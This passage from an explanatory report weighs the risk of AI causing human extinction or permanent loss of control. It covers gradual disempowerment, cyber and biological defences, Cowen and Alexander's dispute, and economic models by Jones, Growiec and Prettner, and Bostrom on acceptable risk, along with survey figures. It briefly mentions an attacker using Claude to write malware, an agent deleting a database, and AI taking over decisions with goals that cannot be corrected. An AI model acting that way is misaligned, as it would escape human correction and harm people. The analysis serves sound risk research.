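Kulveit's argument is least convincing where it assumes that people would let their influence disappear. They would still have votes and property for some time after losing their jobs. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can often fund themselves without taxing citizens heavily. Many of these governments are autocratic, as Kulveit's reasoning would predict. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It has remained one, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. So people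 may be able to keep control if their society has strong institutions before it stops needing their work.

### Whether defences will keep pace

Sceptics note that people have contained every known incident, including the one at Hugging Face. Frightening but limited failures may make a catastrophe less likely. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2023 that Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, might have been the best thing ever to happen to AI safety, because people could see what such models were like. But people can learn from early failures only if those failures resemble later ones and leave people able to respond.

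Sceptics also expect AI to strengthen defences, and computer security is their best example. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in attacks, and one attacker relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software, but the same abilities help defenders. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If defenders run such an agent first and repair everything it finds, attackers with the same agent should find nothing new.

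The defenders' advantage is smaller if the attackers' agent finds different flaws. If each side's agent independently finds 77% of the original flaws, about 18% would be known only to the attackers (0.77 × 0.23). Defenders also have to install the repairs. A hospital or power company needs to know that an AI tool is reliable before using it on critical systems, while an attacker can keep trying an unreliable tool until it works once.

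Defence is harder in biology than in software because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver than a software update. Safeguards are also rare. In one survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% had any. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and users can run it without the developer seeing what they do.

The broadest reply is that institutions will adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control as organisations slowly adopt AI. Von Neumann was also cautiously hopeful, writing that humanity seemed able to come through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble". This hope is most reasonable for gradual disempowerment, which would leave years to notice and respond, and much less so for a new pathogen, which could spread around the world in weeks.

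Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Fraudsters use AI in scams. Of 20 popular apps that make fake nude images, 19 specialised in images of women, according to a study cited in the International AI Safety Report (2026) press release. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania in a given week, although nobody has shown that chatbots cause these crises.

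Changes in the safety report's scope give the critics some support. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel was expected to examine broader concerns. That may be a sensible division of work, but one of the most prominent reviews of AI's dangers now gives less coverage to some present harms.

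The conflict is smaller where the same measure helps with both kinds of harm. Better computer security protects a hospital from today's criminals and also makes it harder for a future AI system to break in. Limits on what an AI agent may do without permission help guard against both a deleted database and a loss of control. Other work, such as screening for dangerous pathogens or removing fake nude images, mostly helps with one kind of harm, so governments still have to decide how much to spend on each kind.

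## Weighing large gains against a chance of catastrophe

AI might cure most diseases and make people many times richer, or it might kill everyone. Cowen thinks elaborate arguments about doom don't deserve much weight, because nobody can foresee specific outcomes well enough. Others have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction the gains could justify, and their answers range from well under 1% to 97%.

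### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

Within days of Cowen's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander thinks people made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive. They assumed it was far off because nobody could predict the date, and then AI improved faster than most of them had expected.

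He couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he built three possible ones and tested them with a story. In the story, astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but few people would conclude that they can safely ignore it.

One version relies on a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none of them killed humanity, so the rate is about zero. Alexander answers that other comparisons give other rates. He says that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one in the human family about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, so the rate is about 100%. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

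Alexander's rival comparison is weaker than he makes it sound. No early human species built its successor, some lived alongside their successors for a long time, and nobody knows how most of them died out. But he only has to show that the choice of comparison needs a defence, and he is right about that. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether to compare it to printing presses or to rival species.

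Another version counts possible futures, which fails because they aren't equally likely or equally specific. If AI could lead to a hundred different futures and everyone dies in only one of them, counting gives a 1% chance of extinction. The aliens could likewise be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, and inventing more harmless stories would make the ship look safer still. A pessimist could use the same method to make extinction look almost certain, by listing a hundred ways to die and only one way to survive.

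In the last version, people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, so the lack of evidence was little reason to think it didn't. He argues that people still have to make their best guess when there is no proof either way.

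These replies defeat the three versions, but Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Suppose AI will either kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them flourishing. If each outcome gets 50%, the total is 150%. Complete ignorance doesn't determine a probability until somebody decides how to divide up the possibilities.

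Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and he criticises Cowen for offering only the phrase "distant possibility". He is right that the phrase could mean 1% or 10%, which would call for very different policies. His own figure is clearer, but the only support he gives for it in the post is that he has thought about the question a lot.

### Which parts of Cowen's case hold

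Cowen's strongest point is that destruction is easier to picture than survival, which is a good reason to distrust vivid stories of doom, including one's own. But this doesn't show how large the risk is, because a biased argument can still have a correct conclusion. Optimists are biased too, since a cured patient is much easier to picture than a failed trial or a distribution system that doesn't work.

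In a 2023 interview, Cowen also asked people who predict doom for a formal model that others could examine, like those climate scientists publish. This is a reasonable demand, especially of people who think extinction is almost certain. Modelers have to state every assumption, and readers can then see which ones matter. But Cowen had no model for his own forecast that the good would considerably outweigh the bad.

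Two economists have since written down a simple model of the kind he asked for. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider four events: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives (probability p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they go wrong later (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then:

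p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability in Growiec and Prettner's equation is one half, the chance of doom is about 19%. They call this case "Radically Agnostic", so the agnosticism Cowen recommends can lead to a number that would alarm most people. But the number depends on how they divided the problem. If doom needed ten separate events and each had a 50% chance, the result would be about 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner describe their probabilities as rough guesses. Their equation makes a disagreement easier to locate, but researchers can't check it against a century of measurements, as they can with a climate model.

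Cowen is also partly right that society has no stable alternative, since a world without advanced AI has dangers of its own. But even if change is unavoidable, people can still influence its speed. They may be able to wait two years for better safety tests, for example, and Cowen's argument doesn't rule that out.

### Jones's calculation

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones works out when faster economic growth would be worth a risk of human extinction. He starts with AI that makes income grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A revised version of the paper, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in an economics journal in 2024.

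Let c be a person's yearly consumption, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones treats death as having a value of zero, so expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is utility, the value of living for a year at consumption c. Running the AI a little longer raises consumption, but it also risks losing everything. The two effects balance when:

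u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about six in the United States today, because economists usually value a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, which is ten. Six is less than ten, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten.

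How soon that happens depends on a parameter called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of fast growth before stopping | Income at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
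| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Readers can check the first row by hand. With γ at 1 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 6 + ln c, which is also the value of a year of life. This value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is about 67%.

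The paper's most important idea is that the benefit people get from economic growth can be limited even if growth is not. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 if income doubles and 7 if income is infinite. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, and few people would take a large risk of death for that.

The answer is also very sensitive to the risk itself. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls from ten to five, which is below today's value of six, so it is best never to start, even with γ at 1. At 1%, with the same γ, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. Jones says he made up both risk figures. A reader who doesn't know which is closer to the truth can't use the model to choose between these options.

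### How longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk of extinction when people start using the AI. If they survive, income either grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, or immediately becomes infinite. He also considers AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

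| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite income | Infinite income and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, doubling lifespans matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra income loses value as people grow richer, but extra years of life are directly comparable to the years lost to extinction. The case for accepting a serious risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on medical advances. If AI made people richer without helping them live longer, a risk of only a few percent would be worth accepting by Jones's figures.

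The 7.1% also depends on what would happen without AI. If people would otherwise stay at today's income forever, a planner with γ at 2 would accept up to a 14% risk of catastrophe for infinite income. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the same benefit, so the acceptable risk falls by half, to 7.1%.

Jones makes no such allowance for medicine, so in his model nobody would ever live longer without AI. This matters most when he gives more weight to future generations. With γ at 2, that extra weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite income from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double, partly because every later generation would also live longer. The 91% is hard to take seriously. If ordinary research would double lifespans within two centuries anyway, AI would only bring the gain forward, and someone who cared about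 every generation equally would risk very little for that.

Jones points out that his models leave out spending on safety and the option to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added several such features. Corrected code from August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice for some parameter values, a result that an error in the first version had hidden.

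### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner use the same kind of utility function but reach far more cautious conclusions. They ask how large an immediate risk of extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The planner discounts welfare by 3% for each year it lies in the future.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
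|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They prefer the third row because most studies of how people behave find a γ above 1. With a cutoff of 0.28%, the planner would refuse even if the risk were a tenth of what many AI researchers estimate.

That answer depends heavily on how far today's consumption is assumed to exceed subsistence. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results require today's consumption to be about 47,000 times that minimum. Someone who consumes $47,000 a year could then survive on one dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, life today would already be 99.5% as good as infinite wealth could make it, so there would be almost nothing to gain from more wealth. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six.

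If the minimum were instead a fiftieth of today's consumption, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 9%. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to policy, although the paper's broader point, that the answer depends heavily on γ, is sound.

Their other main result is that, with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would accept such a large loss because income in the model grows by 30% a year. Losing seven eighths of it sets people back about seven years, after which they are richer than today and still getting richer. This result also depends less on the odd minimum, since with γ at 1 a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, which is fairly close to Jones's figure.

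Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite estimates that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both figures have surely grown. Their calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how much safety a given sum buys. But when the planner would pay more than half of all income to remove the risk, spending could be worthwhile even if most of it failed.

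They also ask how long humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction eventually. The answer is 196 years with γ at 1.5 and 42 years with γ at 1. The planner would accept the end of humanity in exchange for a few rich generations because the discount rate gives little weight to people who come later. At 3% a year, welfare 196 years from now counts for about 1/360 as much as welfare today.

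### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by considering only what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive today will eventually die.

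His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a risk x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

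The 97% limit should not be read as advice. It is based only on the average outcome of a gamble between 1,400 years of life and immediate death, but Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die. It is also based on comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. In a later version, Bostrom discounts future years by 3%, which lowers the limit to about 44%.

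Waiting is a more realistic alternative than never building the system, and Bostrom's models of waiting are more useful. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and s the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

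(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of about 19%. At that level, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch, so further waiting gains nothing. The table applies his formula to other cases.

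| Risk if launched now | Best wait if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, a long wait before launching advanced AI is unnecessary if safety work progresses quickly and pointless if it progresses slowly. If safety work is slow enough, the best choice is therefore to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. This conclusion follows from Bostrom's assumptions, but many people would take it as a reason to reject them.

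He also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test it directly. When he accounts for this, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

This advice depends on the pause happening. A company that has just built the most valuable technology in history would have to leave it unused while its competitors caught up. Bostrom says current leads are only a few months, which leaves little time for a company to pause alone. He also lists ways a badly managed pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several apply to the late pause he favours as well as to an early one.

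In a preface to his online version, Bostrom warns that he left out factors that would matter for deciding what is best overall. Some readers, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, still object to where the argument leads. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

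The three papers differ so much because they count different people and compare AI with different alternatives.

| | Jones | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Everyone, including people born later | Everyone, including people born later | Only people alive today |
| Weight on future generations | Reduced by discounting | Reduced by discounting, usually more steeply | None |
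| What a delay buys | Not modelled | Not modelled | A safer system, while people go on dying |
| Acceptable risk in a central example | 4.9%, or 29% if lifespans double | 0.28% | 97% if the alternative is never |

They calculate how much danger from AI would be acceptable, but none of them estimates how dangerous AI is, so a reader has to find that estimate elsewhere.

### What researchers and the public expect

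The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In late 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In one question, it asked them to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the worst.

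About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, the median estimate for that outcome was 5% and the average was 9%.

The answers varied with small changes in the question. Respondents asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power gave a median of 5%. Those asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind. Most of those invited didn't reply, and the survey predates the coding agents and security incidents of 2026.

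The American public is much gloomier than experts about AI in general. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 17% said positive while 35% said negative. Among 1,013 American AI experts, 56% said positive and 15% negative. In June 2025, half of 5,023 adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

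These polls measure something different from the AI Impacts survey. A person who worries about jobs or fake videos can answer "negative" without having thought about extinction, while a researcher who fears extinction can answer "positive" because they think it is unlikely. AI experts also chose to work on AI, and many earn their living from it, so their optimism about its effects on the country is no more neutral than that of AI companies.

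Forecasts of catastrophe alone vary even more. Growiec and Prettner collect public estimates that run from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; superforecasters put the chance at 0.38%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, and attributed about three of those percentage points to AI. The 5% average may be too low, because Metaculus can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

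A single probability of doom also leaves out much of the forecast, so two people who each say "20%" may be imagining very different futures. In Growiec and Prettner's agnostic case, there is a 19% chance of doom, a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives and a 6% chance of a growth explosion that benefits people. In another of their cases, the chance of doom is almost the same, but transformative AI is certain to arrive and has a 70% chance of staying under human control.

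### Why people with the same forecast disagree

Suppose two people agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone at once and will otherwise make incomes grow by 10% a year, without changing how long people live. In Jones's second model, the highest acceptable risk is 35% for a person with γ close to 1 and 1.9% for a person with γ at 3, so the first should accept the 5% risk and the second should refuse it. More research on AI wouldn't settle their argument, since they disagree only about the value of extra income.

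Alexander and Cowen could also agree that AI will "probably" be good and still reach opposite conclusions. Alexander thinks extinction is less likely than survival, so they both expect the same kind of future. But a 33% chance of losing everything could outweigh a 67% chance of large gains. Someone who asks whether AI will be good on balance may want to know which outcome is most likely or whether the gamble is worth taking.

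The acceptable risk also depends on income. Under Jones's formula with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. In exchange for growth of 10% a year, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the richer one up to 0.8%. This assumes that the growth reaches both of them. If all the extra income went to people who were already rich, the poorer person would face the same risk of death with no gain in income.

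Age similarly leads people to prefer different launch dates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another eight years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait about four years. But an 80-year-old and their grandchild may each prefer the timing that is better for the other.

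The largest disagreement is over how much to count people who don't exist yet. Growiec and Prettner note that if natural disasters were the only threat, humanity would probably survive for at least a few hundred thousand more years. Suppose the figure is 500,000 years and every year counts equally. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 5,000 years of human history on average. On this view, almost any delay that made AI safer would be justified, even if many people alive today died waiting for cures. Someone who counts only existing people could accept the same estimates and still want to launch advanced AI within a few years.

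People also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same 10% risk. He acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because humanity could not recover. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

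Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies rather than to such a planner. These leaders may be unusually willing to take risks, and they also feel pressure from rivals. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. Better safety methods might then fail to make the world safer, because such people could use them as a reason to launch sooner.
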